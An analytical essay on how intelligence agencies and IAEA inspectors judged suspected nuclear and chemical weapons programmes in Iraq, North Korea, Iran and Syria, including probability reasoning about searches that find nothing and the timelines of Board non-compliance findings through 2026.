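UN inspectors had left Iraq in 1998. Under threat of war, Saddam let them return in November 2002. Hans Blix, a Swedish diplomat, ran the UN's new inspectorate, UNMOVIC, which searched for chemical weapons, biological weapons and missiles. Mohamed ElBaradei ran the IAEA, which searched for nuclear weapons.

| Subject | American estimate, October 2002 | Inspectors, by March 2003 | Iraq Survey Group, 2004 |
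|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear programme | Under way again | No sign of a revival | Ended in 1991 |
| Aluminium tubes | For centrifuges, in most agencies' view | For rockets | Rockets the best explanation |
| Uranium from Africa | Iraq trying to buy it | Documents behind the main claim forged | No evidence that Iraq had sought any since 1991 |
| Mobile germ laboratories | In Iraq's possession | None found | None found |
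| Chemical weapons | 100 to 500 tonnes | A few empty warheads; old stocks unaccounted for | Stocks destroyed in 1991; only old leftovers remained |

By late January, two months after returning to Iraq, the IAEA had tentatively concluded that the tubes suited rockets. The forged documents described a supposed deal for Niger to sell uranium to Iraq. An Italian journalist gave copies to the American embassy in Rome on 9 October 2002. The State Department's intelligence bureau doubted them almost at once, but CIA analysts did not look at them critically for months. When the IAEA received them, its staff saw immediately that they were fakes. One mentioned a meeting on "Wednesday, July 7, 2000", which was a Friday. ElBaradei told the Security Council on 7 March 2003 that three months of inspections had produced no evidence or plausible indication that Iraq had revived its nuclear weapons programme.

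The inspectors had an advantage over the analysts in Washington because they could go to the factory, measure the rocket and ask for its drawings. They could also find real violations, such as the Al-Samoud 2 missile, which Iraq's own records showed had flown farther than the permitted 150 kilometres. Iraq began destroying the missiles on 1 March, on Blix's orders. Blix later said that his teams had also searched many places suggested by intelligence services and had found anything in only three cases, none of which involved weapons of mass destruction.

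This did not fully clear Iraq. Blix complained in January that Iraq still seemed not to have accepted disarmament, and Iraqi officials could not document what had happened to their old anthrax and nerve agent. He suspected that some weapons remained. On 7 March he told the Council that verifying Iraq's disarmament would take months rather than years. The inspectors left eleven days later, and the invasion began on 20 March.

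American leaders did not regard the IAEA's verdict as strong evidence. On 16 March Vice President Dick Cheney said on television that ElBaradei was wrong, and reminded viewers that the agency had missed Iraq's programme before. His criticism was fair for the inspections before 1991, when the IAEA had checked only what Iraq declared, but much weaker for those in 2003, when its inspectors could go anywhere.

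### Were the analysts unreasonable?

Investigators in several countries then studied the failure. PBS's *Panel Criticizes CIA for Incorrect Iraq Intelligence* (2004) summarises the 511-page report from the first large American inquiry, which the Senate intelligence committee published in July. The committee found that the agencies had overstated most of their main judgements or lacked evidence for them. According to the Arms Control Association's *Iraq Intelligence Failures*, it also concluded that the information available at the time had already indicated that the tubes were for rockets. The committee partly blamed "group think", a shared assumption that Iraq had weapons. Its chairman, Pat Roberts, told reporters that the judgements were "unreasonable" as well as wrong, according to the Associated Press's *Senate report*.

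In Britain, a committee under Lord Butler, a former head of the civil service, reported the same month. It found no deliberate distortion, but said that the government's published dossier had gone to the outer limits of the intelligence and left out its caveats. It also thought that analysts had overreacted to their earlier mistakes about Iraq. The CIA had decided in June 2003 that it no longer had enough evidence that Iraq had sought uranium abroad, but Butler's committee thought the British claim that Iraq had sought it in Africa was well-founded, because it relied on other intelligence about an Iraqi visit to Niger in 1999. The Iraq Survey Group, then under Charles Duelfer, learned from Iraqi officials that the visit had been about something else.

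Duelfer's report, published in the autumn of 2004, argued that Saddam had a reason to destroy his weapons because he wanted sanctions lifted. But he also wanted Iran and his enemies at home to fear him, so he left others unsure whether he still had them. The report said he hoped to resume his weapons programmes later. The WMD Commission's unanimous *Report to the President of the United States* (2005) made 74 recommendations and concluded that the agencies should have been "less wrong" and franker about what they did not know.

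Robert Jervis, a political scientist at Columbia University who had reviewed the failure for the CIA, disagreed with the Senate committee. In *Why Intelligence Fails* (2010), he argued that the agencies' conclusion was wrong but reasonable. Saddam had used chemical weapons, lied to inspectors for years and put up with ruinous sanctions when he could apparently have ended them by cooperating fully. The most natural explanation was that he had something to hide. Jervis thought better methods would have made the agencies less certain but would not have led them to the opposite conclusion. In his view, their real fault was failing to notice, or to tell anyone, that they were relying much more on Saddam's past and on what seemed plausible than on specific evidence.

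Jervis is right about the main conclusion, and the WMD Commission came close to agreeing with him. It doubted that even careful study of Iraqi politics would have changed the agencies' minds, because the specialists on Iraqi politics also assumed that Saddam would keep his weapons. Pat Roberts's word better fits some of the specific judgements, such as the one about the tubes, where the facts were available to the agencies.

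The main disagreement is over how much Iraq's obstruction should have counted as evidence of guilt. If an analyst starts at 50 per cent and thinks a guilty government is ten times as likely to obstruct inspectors as an innocent one, obstruction should raise the estimate to 91 per cent. If the ratio is only two, the estimate rises to 67 per cent. To estimate the ratio, the analyst has to imagine why an innocent Saddam might obstruct, and few people tried. A CIA review from January 2006, obtained by the National Security Archive (2012), admitted this and faulted the agency's analysts for not looking at events "through an Iraqi prism". According to Time's summary of the agency's explanation, the CIA believed Saddam was still lying because he had lied before.

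Iraq's efforts to cooperate could also look like guilt. In his speech at the UN, Powell played an intercepted conversation in which one Iraqi officer told another to remove the words "nerve agents" wherever they came up. Powell presented it as proof that Iraq was deceiving the inspectors. The Arms Control Association's *Pentagon Details Hussein's Pre-Invasion Efforts* describes a later US military study, based on captured Iraqi records, which concluded that Powell had misread the conversation, because the Iraqi government was by then trying to comply and officers were clearing away traces of old programmes. An officer hiding real nerve agent might have given the same order, so the recording was weak evidence either way (a likelihood ratio close to one).

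*The CIA misread Saddam*, published in The Vindicator in 2004, reported that Saddam also misread American intentions, partly because he thought the CIA was much better at spying than it was. If he believed the CIA already knew the truth about his weapons, he had less reason to prove it.

### When finding nothing counts as proof

CIA nuclear analysts told the WMD Commission that they could not imagine concluding that Iraq was *not* rebuilding its programme unless a very well-placed and reliable informant had told them so. When Iraq said the tubes were for rockets, analysts called this a cover story. When analysts could not find the mobile laboratories in satellite images, they concluded that Iraq had hidden them well. One CIA memorandum cited the UN inspectors' "years of fruitless searches" as a sign of good concealment.

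This reasoning breaks the rules of probability. Before a search, an observer's estimate of guilt must equal the average of the estimates that he expects to hold afterwards, weighted by how likely each result is:

P(guilty) = P(find) × P(guilty if find) + P(no find) × P(guilty if no find)

If finding a laboratory would raise the estimated probability of a weapons programme, finding nothing has to lower it. An observer who becomes more suspicious in both cases either started with the wrong estimate or is not using the search as evidence.

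When a search finds nothing, how far analysts should lower their estimate depends on how good the search was, as with the missing debris after the Vela flash. Suppose analysts are 80 per cent sure that a hidden programme exists, and that a search would never produce a false discovery.

| Chance that the search would find a real programme | Estimate of guilt after it finds nothing |
|---|---|
| 10 per cent | 78 per cent |
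| 50 per cent | 67 per cent |
| 90 per cent | 29 per cent |

Analysts who have learned that the target is good at hiding are right to use the top row. After India's tests, a clean satellite photograph of a desert deserved little weight. But even in that row, a search that finds nothing lowers the estimate a little and never raises it, and repeated searches lower it further. If each has a 50 per cent chance of finding a real programme and they are independent, three that find nothing bring the estimate down to 33 per cent. By March 2003 the inspectors had made hundreds of visits. These did not prove that Iraq had no programme, because many were not independent tests of the same claim and nobody could search the whole country. But they should have lowered the confidence of a government that was relying on particular buildings, tubes and trucks.

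Analysts can test the belief that a target is deceiving them. When photographs showed a wall where Curveball's mobile laboratories were supposed to drive through, CIA analysts guessed that Iraq might have put up a temporary wall to fool the satellites. If so, the wall might have appeared in photographs from some dates and not others. The guess should also have made the analysts more doubtful of Curveball's story, because each extra deception it required made it less probable. When CIA interviewers finally asked Curveball about the wall in March 2004, he could not or would not explain it.

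## North Korea and Iran before the nuclear inspectorate's board

After missing Iraq's secret enrichment work, the IAEA improved its sampling, and member governments showed it more of their satellite photographs. The North Korean case, an early test of these methods, took about nine months from the first anomaly to a finding of non-compliance. Under the same rules, Iran's first case took three years and its second took more than six.

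### Plutonium that did not match its waste

North Korea joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985, but its inspection agreement came into force only on 10 April 1992. On 4 May it gave the IAEA a list of its nuclear material, which included about 100 grams of plutonium, roughly one eightieth of the 8 kilograms the agency treats as enough for a bomb. North Korea said it had extracted the plutonium in a single operation in 1990, from damaged fuel rods taken out of a small reactor at Yongbyon.

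A reactor turns some of the uranium in its fuel into plutonium. A reprocessing plant dissolves the used fuel and separates the plutonium chemically, which leaves radioactive waste. The inspectors took samples of the plutonium and the waste, and swabbed the insides of the glove boxes, the sealed cabinets where technicians had handled the purified metal. In July 1992 the results began to contradict North Korea's declaration. *North Korean Plutonium Production* (Albright, 1994) describes three contradictions.

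One mismatch was between North Korea's plutonium and the waste from producing it. When uranium-238 absorbs a neutron in a reactor, it turns into plutonium-239. If the fuel stays in longer, some of the plutonium-239 absorbs another neutron and becomes plutonium-240. The share of plutonium-240 therefore shows how long the fuel was in the reactor. Reprocessing hardly changes that share, because the two isotopes are chemically almost identical, so plutonium should match the traces of it left in its own waste. North Korea's samples did not match, which meant that some of the waste had come from other fuel and that there should have been other plutonium too. Hans Blix, then head of the IAEA, compared the samples to "two gloves which don't match" in a briefing to the Security Council, published by the IAEA (1993).

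Another contradiction was about dates. Plutonium-241 decays into americium-241, and half of it is gone in about 14.3 years. Purifying plutonium removes the americium, which then builds up again from almost nothing. After *t* years,

americium-241 ÷ plutonium-241 = 2^(*t*/14.3) − 1

The ratio of americium-241 to plutonium-241 is about 5 per cent one year after purification, 10 per cent after two and 16 per cent after three. The glove-box samples pointed to separate campaigns in 1989, 1990 and 1991. Poor purification would leave some americium behind and make plutonium look older than it was, which might explain the 1989 date but not the 1991 one.

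The isotopes also suggested that the fuel had spent longer in the reactor than North Korea claimed, so it would have contained more plutonium.

North Korea answered that its waste had mixed with older waste from a 1975 experiment, and that the IAEA had misjudged how unevenly the reactor irradiated its fuel. Some American and IAEA officials thought these explanations could account for a few of the inconsistencies, but not for the evidence from the glove boxes.

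The ratios could show that North Korea had reprocessed more fuel, but not how much. The missing plutonium was at most a few tens of grams if the extra fuel came from a small research reactor, but could be several kilograms if the fuel came from the Yongbyon reactor. The best way to find out was to look for the rest of the waste. Blix told the Council that a few kilograms of plutonium take up no more room than a fist, while each kilogram leaves about 200 cubic metres of waste.

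### The Board sets a deadline

Satellite photographs showed two places where the waste might be. One was a building about 150 metres from the reprocessing plant. Two IAEA officials had visited it in September 1992 and seen a single storey with military equipment inside. Older photographs, taken before someone piled earth around the lower floor, showed two storeys and trenches leading towards the plant. The other site was laid out like a nuclear waste store the inspectors knew near Baghdad. North Korea had covered it with earth, erased the road and planted trees.

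The IAEA could demand a "special inspection", but it had never done so at an undeclared site. Blix first tried to arrange an informal visit under North Korea's standing invitation to him, because he thought its government would accept this more easily. These efforts lasted from the end of November until February. North Korea said that the sites were military and objected to the agency's use of another country's intelligence.

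IAEA's *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993) sets out what happened next.

| Date in 1993 | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 February | Blix formally requests access to both sites |
| 25 February | The Board calls the access "essential and urgent" and asks Blix to report within a month |
| 12 March | North Korea announces that it will leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty |
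| 18 March | The Board confirms that the inspection agreement still applies and sets a meeting for 31 March |
| 19 March | Blix warns that he will report non-compliance if inspectors do not get access |
| 1 April | The Board finds non-compliance and refers the case to the Security Council |

The last stage took only 51 days because the Board had to decide whether North Korea had let the inspectors in, rather than whether it was hiding plutonium. North Korea had clearly not let them in. The Board also found that the agency could not verify that North Korea had kept its nuclear material out of weapons. This finding was about what the inspectors knew. China and Libya voted against the resolution, according to The Independent.

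An innocent government might also refuse to let foreigners into a military building. But the IAEA had offered to discuss ways of protecting military secrets, so an innocent government would have had good reason to accept.

### What the finding did not settle

North Korea suspended its withdrawal from the treaty in June 1993, days before it would have taken effect, and then negotiated for a year without giving access to the two sites. The reactor still held useful evidence. North Korea claimed that almost all its fuel had been there since 1986. Inspectors could have measured a few hundred rods from known positions to check whether that was true or whether North Korea had already removed and reprocessed an earlier load.

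In May 1994 the North Koreans began emptying the reactor without the measures the IAEA had asked for. They had said the job would take two months, but with a new machine that Western intelligence had not known about, and apparently working around the clock, they removed almost half the fuel by 27 May. On 2 June the agency declared that it could no longer select the rods it needed. In about three weeks it had lost some of the best remaining evidence in a dispute that had lasted nearly two years.

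Washington then sought UN sanctions, but China and Japan opposed them. The IAEA's Board penalised North Korea by suspending technical aid worth about $250,000 a year, and North Korea left the agency. Former President Jimmy Carter flew to Pyongyang, and on 22 June President Bill Clinton announced that North Korea had agreed to freeze its programme. The freeze applied to future plutonium production but did not account for past production.

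Albright estimated that North Korea might have separated 6 to 13 kilograms of plutonium before the inspections, enough for one or two bombs. He warned that such estimates might be high, because nobody wanted to underestimate. Jeffrey Lewis writes in *North Korean Reprocessing Campaigns* that American agencies had seen the reactor shut for 70 days in 1989, long enough to unload fuel, but he does not think the evidence proved that North Korea had enough plutonium for a bomb. Ten years after North Korea's declaration, the IAEA still could not say whether the declaration was complete (*Report by the Director General*, 2002). North Korea tested a nuclear weapon in 2006.

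### Iran, 2002 to 2006

In August 2002 an Iranian opposition group in exile revealed that Iran was building a uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. Building it in secret was not itself a breach, because the rules Iran then followed required it to give the IAEA the design only 180 days before nuclear material arrived. But the inspectors who followed up found that Iran had been experimenting with nuclear material for years without declaring it. Mohamed ElBaradei, Blix's successor, listed these breaches in a report in November 2003.

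The Board did not call the breaches in ElBaradei's November 2003 report non-compliance. Britain, France and Germany had just persuaded Iran to suspend enrichment and accept wider inspections, and they feared that a referral to the Security Council would wreck the arrangement. The Board found Iran non-compliant only on 24 September 2005, the month after Iran restarted a plant that prepares uranium for enrichment. The vote was 22 to one, with twelve abstentions. The finding relied on the same breaches, which ElBaradei had reported 22 months earlier. Most of the delay was therefore in political confirmation.

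The inspectors did use the time to clear up one anomaly, particles of highly enriched uranium on Iranian equipment, which could have meant that Iran was secretly making bomb material. Iran said the particles had arrived on second-hand centrifuge parts from abroad. Pakistan, where the parts came from, eventually supplied samples for comparison, and in 2005 the agency concluded that Iran's explanation was right for most of the particles. If the Board had treated the particles as proof of secret production in 2003, it would have raised a false alarm on that point.

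The Board reported Iran to the Security Council in February 2006. The Council ordered the country to halt some of its nuclear work and, when Iran refused, imposed several rounds of sanctions.

### The two clocks in the 2015 deal

In 2015 Iran agreed with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China to limit its nuclear programme and enrich uranium to no more than 3.67 per cent. In return, the other countries lifted sanctions. American negotiators said the limits would keep Iran about a year away from having enough material for a bomb. The agreement also set deadlines for two kinds of dispute that had dragged on before.

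The first deadline was for access to sites that Iran had not declared. The inspectors had to explain their suspicion and ask for clarification. If the answer did not satisfy them, they could request access. Iran and the agency then had 14 days to agree on a visit or some other way to resolve the concern. If they failed, a commission of the deal's eight participants (Iran, the six other countries and the European Union) had 7 days to decide. Five votes were enough, so the four Western governments and the EU could outvote Iran, Russia and China. Iran then had 3 days to comply, so the process could take up to 24 days from the request for access.

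The second deadline was for restoring sanctions. Under Resolution 2231, with which the Security Council endorsed the deal, any participating state could notify the Council of "significant non-performance" by another. The old sanctions would then return automatically unless the Council passed a resolution within 30 days to keep them lifted. Because a veto could block only that resolution, no permanent member could use one to stop the sanctions from returning. Diplomats called this mechanism "snapback".

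| Step | Time limit |
|---|---|
| Iran and the inspectors try to agree on access | 14 days |
| The commission decides | 7 days |
| Iran complies | 3 days |
| If it refuses, the commission and foreign ministers consider a complaint | 35 days |
| The Security Council is notified and sanctions return | 30 days |
| Total | 89 days |

These limits did not cover the period before the agency requested access, when it was still asking for explanations. The participants could also agree to extend the complaint stage.

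Critics of the deal said Iran could clean up a suspect building in 24 days. Defenders of the deal replied that uranium leaves traces that are very hard to remove. Evidence from Turquzabad, a warehouse site near Tehran, later gave some support to both sides.

### Six years over uranium particles

In early 2019 IAEA inspectors took samples at Turquzabad, which Israel had publicly identified as a store for secret nuclear material. Iran had already removed items from the site and cleaned it, but the inspectors still found particles of processed uranium, as defenders of the nuclear deal had expected. The inspectors could not determine from the particles where the material had gone.

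The IAEA Board summarised the investigation in *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025). Turquzabad had held equipment and possibly nuclear material from a secret programme that Iran ran until the early 2000s. Iran had failed to declare nuclear material and activities there and at two other sites, Varamin and Lavisan-Shian. The agency could not establish whether the uranium had been used up, mixed with declared stocks or hidden elsewhere. The violations were at least 15 years old when the first anomaly appeared.

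By then the 24-day limit was of little use. The United States had left the deal in 2018, and the remaining Western members of the commission had only four of the five votes they needed. In January 2020 the IAEA asked to visit two more sites under its ordinary inspection rules, and Iran did not agree until August. In February 2021 Iran stopped applying the deal's inspection terms.

Between June 2020 and November 2024 the Board passed five resolutions calling on Iran to cooperate. Iran gave explanations that the inspectors did not find technically credible, and insisted it had declared everything. On 12 June 2025 the Board found Iran in non-compliance, by 19 votes to 3 with 11 abstentions (UN Geneva, 2025). As with North Korea, the finding rested on a failure to cooperate, so the Board did not have to prove what had happened to the uranium. But North Korea was given a deadline of about a month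 and refused outright, while Iran kept talking and sometimes let inspectors in, which gave hesitant governors a reason to wait.

Meanwhile Iran's breakout time was shrinking, because after the American withdrawal it began enriching uranium far above the deal's limit. In July 2024 the US Secretary of State, Antony Blinken, said that Iran was probably one or two weeks from being able to produce material for a weapon. It would still have had to build the weapon. By June 2025 the IAEA estimated that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to up to 60 per cent. That contains about 265 kilograms of uranium-235, ten times the amount the agency treats as enough for a bomb. The inspectors could see this stockpile because Iran declared it. The Board had spent six years on an inquiry into old experiments, and none of its procedures could produce a response within two weeks.

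Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites on 13 June, the day after the finding. The vote is unlikely to have caused the attack, which must have taken far longer than a day to prepare and was already being discussed before the governors voted. The United States bombed three sites on 22 June, and by the end of the month the IAEA had withdrawn its inspectors for their safety.

### Snapback, August to October 2025

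Resolution 2231 was due to expire on 18 October 2025, and the power to restore sanctions would expire with it. Britain, France and Germany offered to postpone the date if Iran let inspectors back, accounted for its enriched uranium and resumed talks with Washington. Iran did not meet these terms, and on 28 August the three countries notified the Security Council, which started the 30-day process for restoring sanctions.

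Iran and the IAEA signed an agreement in Cairo on 9 September on how inspections might resume, but the Europeans did not think it was enough. On 19 September the Council voted on a resolution to keep the sanctions lifted. It needed nine votes and got four, from Russia, China, Pakistan and Algeria. On 26 September Russia and China proposed a six-month delay, which also got four votes. The sanctions returned the next evening, New York time.

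Iran, Russia and China rejected the result. They argued that the Europeans had not completed the deal's dispute procedure and had broken their own promises under it, so the European notification had no legal effect. In 2020 the first Trump administration had tried to trigger snapback two years after leaving the deal, and 13 of the Council's 15 members disputed its right to do so. The European claim was much stronger, because the three European countries were still in the deal. But no court ruled on it, and governments that reject the sanctions can decline to enforce them.

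Snapback also restored only the sanctions. Reviving the system for monitoring them took ordinary decisions, which Russia and China could block. They opposed reactivating the Council's sanctions committee (Massoud, 2026, *Russia and China oppose push to reactivate UN Iran sanctions committee*). A week later, on 17 September 2026, they vetoed an American draft to extend UN monitoring that had 11 votes in favour (Massoud, 2026, *Russia and China veto US draft to extend UN monitoring*).

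### Fifteen months to send a report

The IAEA's Statute sets no date by which the Board must report non-compliance to the Security Council. In 1993 the Board found North Korea in non-compliance and referred the case in the same resolution. In June 2025 it said it would consider the timing of a report on Iran later.

The UK government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026), a joint statement with France, Germany and the United States, lists what followed. The Board put off the report in September and November 2025 and in March and June 2026, each time to give Iran another chance. In November 2025 it passed a resolution demanding information about the uranium, and Iran responded by cancelling the Cairo agreement (Davenport, *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*, 2025). A new war began on 28 February 2026, and more nuclear sites were attacked. In its resolution of 10 June, *Implementation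 of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (IAEA, 2026), the Board regretted that Iran had done nothing in a year to remedy its non-compliance.

On 9 September 2026, the governors finally voted 23 to 3, with 8 abstentions, to report Iran to the UN Security Council. Russia, China and Niger voted against, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026), which describes Council action as unlikely because Russia and China have vetoes.

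According to IntelliNews' *IAEA board reports Iran to Security Council* (2026), Iran objected that there was no non-compliance to report because American and Israeli attacks had made inspections impossible. This is a serious response to the complaint about the bombed sites, and the IAEA itself has acknowledged that the attacks created an unprecedented situation. But it doesn't address the Board's June 2025 finding, which was made before the attacks began and concerned uranium that Iran had failed to explain for six years.

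Iran did let inspectors into the Bushehr power station later in September. In November, according to JNS's *Iran says IAEA can’t resume inspections until US military threat removed*, Iran told the agency that other inspections could not restart while the United States was threatening to attack. The agency reported that it did not know exactly where a new enrichment plant at Isfahan was, or whether the plant held any nuclear material.

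The Security Council discussed the case on 27 October, but only after Russia and China lost a vote, 11 to 2, on whether to hold the meeting (News, *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant IAEA access*, 2026). On 2 December Iran's UN envoy wrote that Resolution 2231 had expired and that the Council had no basis for further meetings on it (Tehran Times, *Iran rejects UN Sec. Gen.’s report on expired resolution 2231*, 2026).

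The IAEA believes that more than 200 kilograms of Iran's uranium enriched to 60 per cent survived at one site, according to The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UNSC*. The agency aims to detect within a month if a state diverts enough of such material for a bomb. By November 2026, its inspectors had been unable to check Iran's stockpile for 17 months.

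## Syria's al-Kibar reactor, bombed before any formal finding

On 6 September 2007, Israeli aircraft destroyed a building near al-Kibar, in Syria's eastern province of Deir ez-Zor, that American and Israeli intelligence had identified as a secret nuclear reactor. The IAEA's Board did not find Syria in non-compliance until June 2011, and inspectors could not confirm that the building was a reactor until 2026. By contrast, Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025, the day after the Board found against Iran.

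Syria had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1969 and ran one small research reactor in Damascus, which the IAEA inspected. No government told the agency about al-Kibar until more than seven months after the strike.

### Two timelines for one building

The intelligence dates below come mainly from the U.S. government's *Background Briefing with Senior U.S. Officials on Syria's Covert Nuclear Reactor* (2008), at which unnamed officials explained their evidence to reporters.

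| Date | Intelligence agencies and governments | IAEA and its Board |
|---|---|---|
| 2001 | US agencies learn of contacts between North Korean nuclear officials and senior Syrians; construction probably begins | – |
| 2003 | They judge that the contacts are probably nuclear | – |
| 2005–06 | Reports point to Deir ez-Zor; a satellite search finds a large unidentified building | – |
| Spring 2007 | They obtain photographs of the interior | – |
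| 6 September 2007 | Israel bombs the building | – |
| October 2007 | Syria demolishes and buries the remains | – |
| April 2008 | Washington publishes its case | The agency receives the information |
| June 2008 | – | Inspectors visit and take samples, which contain uranium particles |
| 24 May 2011 | – | The Director General reports that the building was "very likely" a reactor |
| 9 June 2011 | – | The Board finds non-compliance |

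American analysts noticed an anomaly in 2001 and were sure of their explanation in the spring of 2007, about six years later. Syria took about as long to build the reactor. For most of that time, the analysts knew who was cooperating but not on what or where.

Finding the building did not settle whether it was a reactor. The only good satellite photograph showed a plain box with none of the heavy power supply, ventilation or cooling equipment that analysts look for. Syria had put up thin outer walls and a false roof to change the building's outline, and the site lay in a canyon, behind a bank of earth.

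The decisive evidence was photographs taken on the ground. Ynet's *Ex-CIA director* describes Meir Dagan, the head of Israel's foreign intelligence service, the Mossad, bringing photographs of the reactor to the CIA's director, Michael Hayden. American officials had dozens of their own, taken at different stages of construction, but would not say where they came from. They first had to establish that the pictures showed the building near al-Kibar, so they matched windows, doors and holes in the walls to the satellite photographs, and followed a ventilation duct from a space inside the building to the window where it came out.

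### The evidence for a reactor

The photographs showed a gas-cooled, graphite-moderated reactor, a type that can run on natural uranium and so does not require an enrichment plant. North Korea's reactor at Yongbyon is of this type, and according to the American officials no other country had built one in 35 years. The tubes for control rods and refuelling formed a similar pattern in both reactors.

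The officials also considered other uses for the building. It had no power lines, so it was not meant to generate electricity, and Syria already had facilities better suited to research. The site had no turbines or fuel tanks for an oil-fired power station, and no pipes for irrigation.

The inspectors could not rely only on pictures supplied by an accuser. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Syrian Arab Republic* (2011) describes how they measured the building on commercial satellite images from 2001 to 2007, allowed for the large part that was underground, and found its dimensions comparable to Yongbyon's. They also bought a radar image of the ruins, which agreed with photographs from two governments that showed a central hall, a cylindrical radiation shield, shielded rooms for heat exchangers and a pond for used fuel.

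The cooling system was visible from outside. Pumps drew water from the Euphrates, and a separate pipe returned it to the river downstream. The pumps could carry away 25 megawatts of heat, as much as the Yongbyon reactor produced.

Syria maintained that the building was a military installation connected with missiles. The agency compared Syria's explanations with its own observations.

| Syria's explanation | What the IAEA found |
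|---|---|
| The building was for missiles | Its layout, materials and openings did not suit assembling, storing or launching missiles, and such work would not need so much water |
| The pumps supplied a civilian water plant 5 kilometres away | Syria connected them to the plant only after the bombing |
| The area had too little electricity for a reactor | The site had buried high-voltage equipment, possibly enough for one |
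| The uranium particles came from Israel's missiles | The particles' shape and distribution made this unlikely |
| Barite, a mineral used in radiation shielding, was for hospital radiotherapy rooms | The shipping papers gave its use as acid filtration, and Syria stopped the deliveries after the bombing |

The pumps are the best evidence in the table, because Syria changed them to fit its story. The uranium particles are weaker evidence than they seem, because the agency could not work out where they came from and, according to the American account, nobody had yet loaded fuel into the reactor. The agency also found graphite, but the grains were too small to show whether the material was pure enough for a reactor.

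### High confidence in a reactor, low confidence in a bomb

In 2007 the CIA told President George W. Bush it had high confidence that the building was a reactor and that Syria and North Korea had cooperated on nuclear work for a decade. It had medium confidence that North Koreans were helping to build the reactor, and low confidence that the reactor was part of a nuclear weapons programme.

The analysts believed that the reactor was for weapons, because they saw no other sensible use for its plutonium and doubted that Syria would take on the expense and political risk for anything else. They rated their confidence low because they had inferred this and had little direct evidence, not because they thought a weapons programme unlikely.

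A plutonium bomb requires fuel, a reactor, a reprocessing plant and a weapon design, and the agencies had found only the reactor. When reporters asked in 2008 about a reprocessing plant and the fuel, one official agreed that the project made no sense without the plant, and the officials had nothing they could share about the fuel. The Jerusalem Post's *Book excerpt*, from a history of the operation, reports that Hayden also told Bush he could not find the team that would build a warhead.

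Accounts differ on how Hayden presented this. Arms Control Wonk (2011) cites a participant in the meetings who recalled him stressing the low rating to make his uncertainty clear. In the Ynet article, he tells Bush that the reactor "is part of a weapons program". He may have said both, since the analysts did believe the reactor was part of one.

Israel's prime minister, Ehud Olmert, wanted the United States to bomb the reactor, but Bush paid most attention to the doubt. After the false finding on Iraq, he could hardly act without a firm judgement from his intelligence agencies. According to Ynet's summary of his memoirs, he told Olmert that he could not justify attacking a sovereign country unless those agencies would "stand up and say it's a weapons program".

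Bush had also considered a covert raid, but his advisers thought it too risky to get a team in and out undetected. According to The Jewish Chronicle, Elliott Abrams, a Middle East adviser to Bush, recalled a meeting on 17 June 2007 at which only Vice President Dick Cheney favoured bombing. Bush proposed going to the United Nations and backing diplomacy with the threat of force. Olmert answered that Israel could not live with a Syrian reactor and would act.

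Olmert did not claim to have found the missing pieces, but he argued that Syria's secretive military research centre might be hiding the weapons work, and that the reactor was dangerous even if nobody could prove this. By O'Neill's rule, two governments that thought a weapons programme equally likely could still decide differently, depending on which mistake they feared more. Israel, Syria's neighbour and enemy, called the reactor a threat to its existence, while Bush had already gone to war in Iraq over weapons that did not exist.

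The low rating was a reason not to bomb, but it had no bearing on whether Syria had broken its obligations. When Mohamed ElBaradei, then head of the IAEA, received the American information, he explained that Syria had to report even the planning of a nuclear facility (VOA quotes his statement). An undeclared reactor was therefore a violation whatever its purpose, as the inland early-warning radar at Krasnoyarsk had been. By the spring of 2007 Washington had high confidence that the site was a reactor, which was the fact that mattered legally, and could have told the inspectors.

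### What was left for the inspectors

Syria began clearing the ruins within days of the strike. Crews worked mostly at night or under tarpaulins and cut holes in the building, probably to remove heavy equipment. On 10 October 2007 they blew up the rest. By the end of the month they had buried the debris, and they later put up a light metal building there. The demolition helped American analysts by stripping away the outer walls and briefly exposing the reinforced concrete structures around the reactor to satellites.

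The US government said nothing in public for seven months. Officials explained in April 2008 that they had feared publicity would push Syria to retaliate against Israel and start a wider war. They had briefed 22 members of Congress the previous autumn, and The Washington Times (2008) reported that senior members complained of a "veil of secrecy".

Inspectors reached the site in June 2008, nine months after the strike, and Syria did not let them return. They asked for access to the debris, salvaged equipment, remains of the munitions and three other locations that might have supported the reactor. Syria refused, saying these were military matters. The agency replied, as it had to North Korea, that its inspection agreements make no exception for military sites.

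The bombing also gave Syria an excuse for the uranium, which its officials blamed on the Israeli missiles. The inspectors could have tested this claim with pieces of the missiles, or with information about them from Israel, but they received neither.

In its 2011 assessment, the agency called the building "very likely" a reactor. It added in a footnote that absolute proof is not possible in such cases, so it has to draw reasonable inferences. It also regretted that governments had not told it about the site in time, and that Israel had used force before the agency could establish the facts.

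In June 2011 a divided Board found against Syria and reported the case to the Security Council. The agency had by then been sending Syria requests for almost three years. The governors had a harder question than in the North Korean case, because they had to decide what a demolished building had been.

### New evidence, 2024 to 2026

After 2011 the case stalled. In February 2012 Syria promised to send a detailed reply later, citing the security situation in the country, where civil war had begun. According to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Syrian Arab Republic* (2024), no reply had arrived eleven years later. Rafael Grossi, the agency's head, reopened talks with President Bashar al-Assad in Damascus in March 2024. That June, Syria let inspectors take samples at two of the three related locations, and later gave them access to the third.

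Assad fell in December 2024. In June 2025 the new president, Ahmad al-Sharaa, promised the agency unrestricted access. The Arms Control Association (2025) reports that samples inspectors had taken at one of the three locations contained many particles of chemically processed natural uranium. Some of the particles were consistent with turning ore concentrate into uranium oxide, an early step in making fuel. The new government said it had no information that could explain them.

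On 17 July 2026 Syria wrote to the agency about an undeclared site. American officials told the news site Axios in August that the material there was yellowcake, a refined ore, according to the Arms Control Association's *Syria Declares Newly Discovered Nuclear Materials to IAEA*. Inspectors who entered the site found material much closer to a working reactor programme. Zappei (2026), in *Syria site infrastructure 'consistent with nuclear reactor'*, lists about 73 tonnes of natural uranium metal, of which 55 tonnes were fuel rods and the rest scrap and waste. Grossi said the inspectors had to break down walls and squeeze through narrow passages to reach it.

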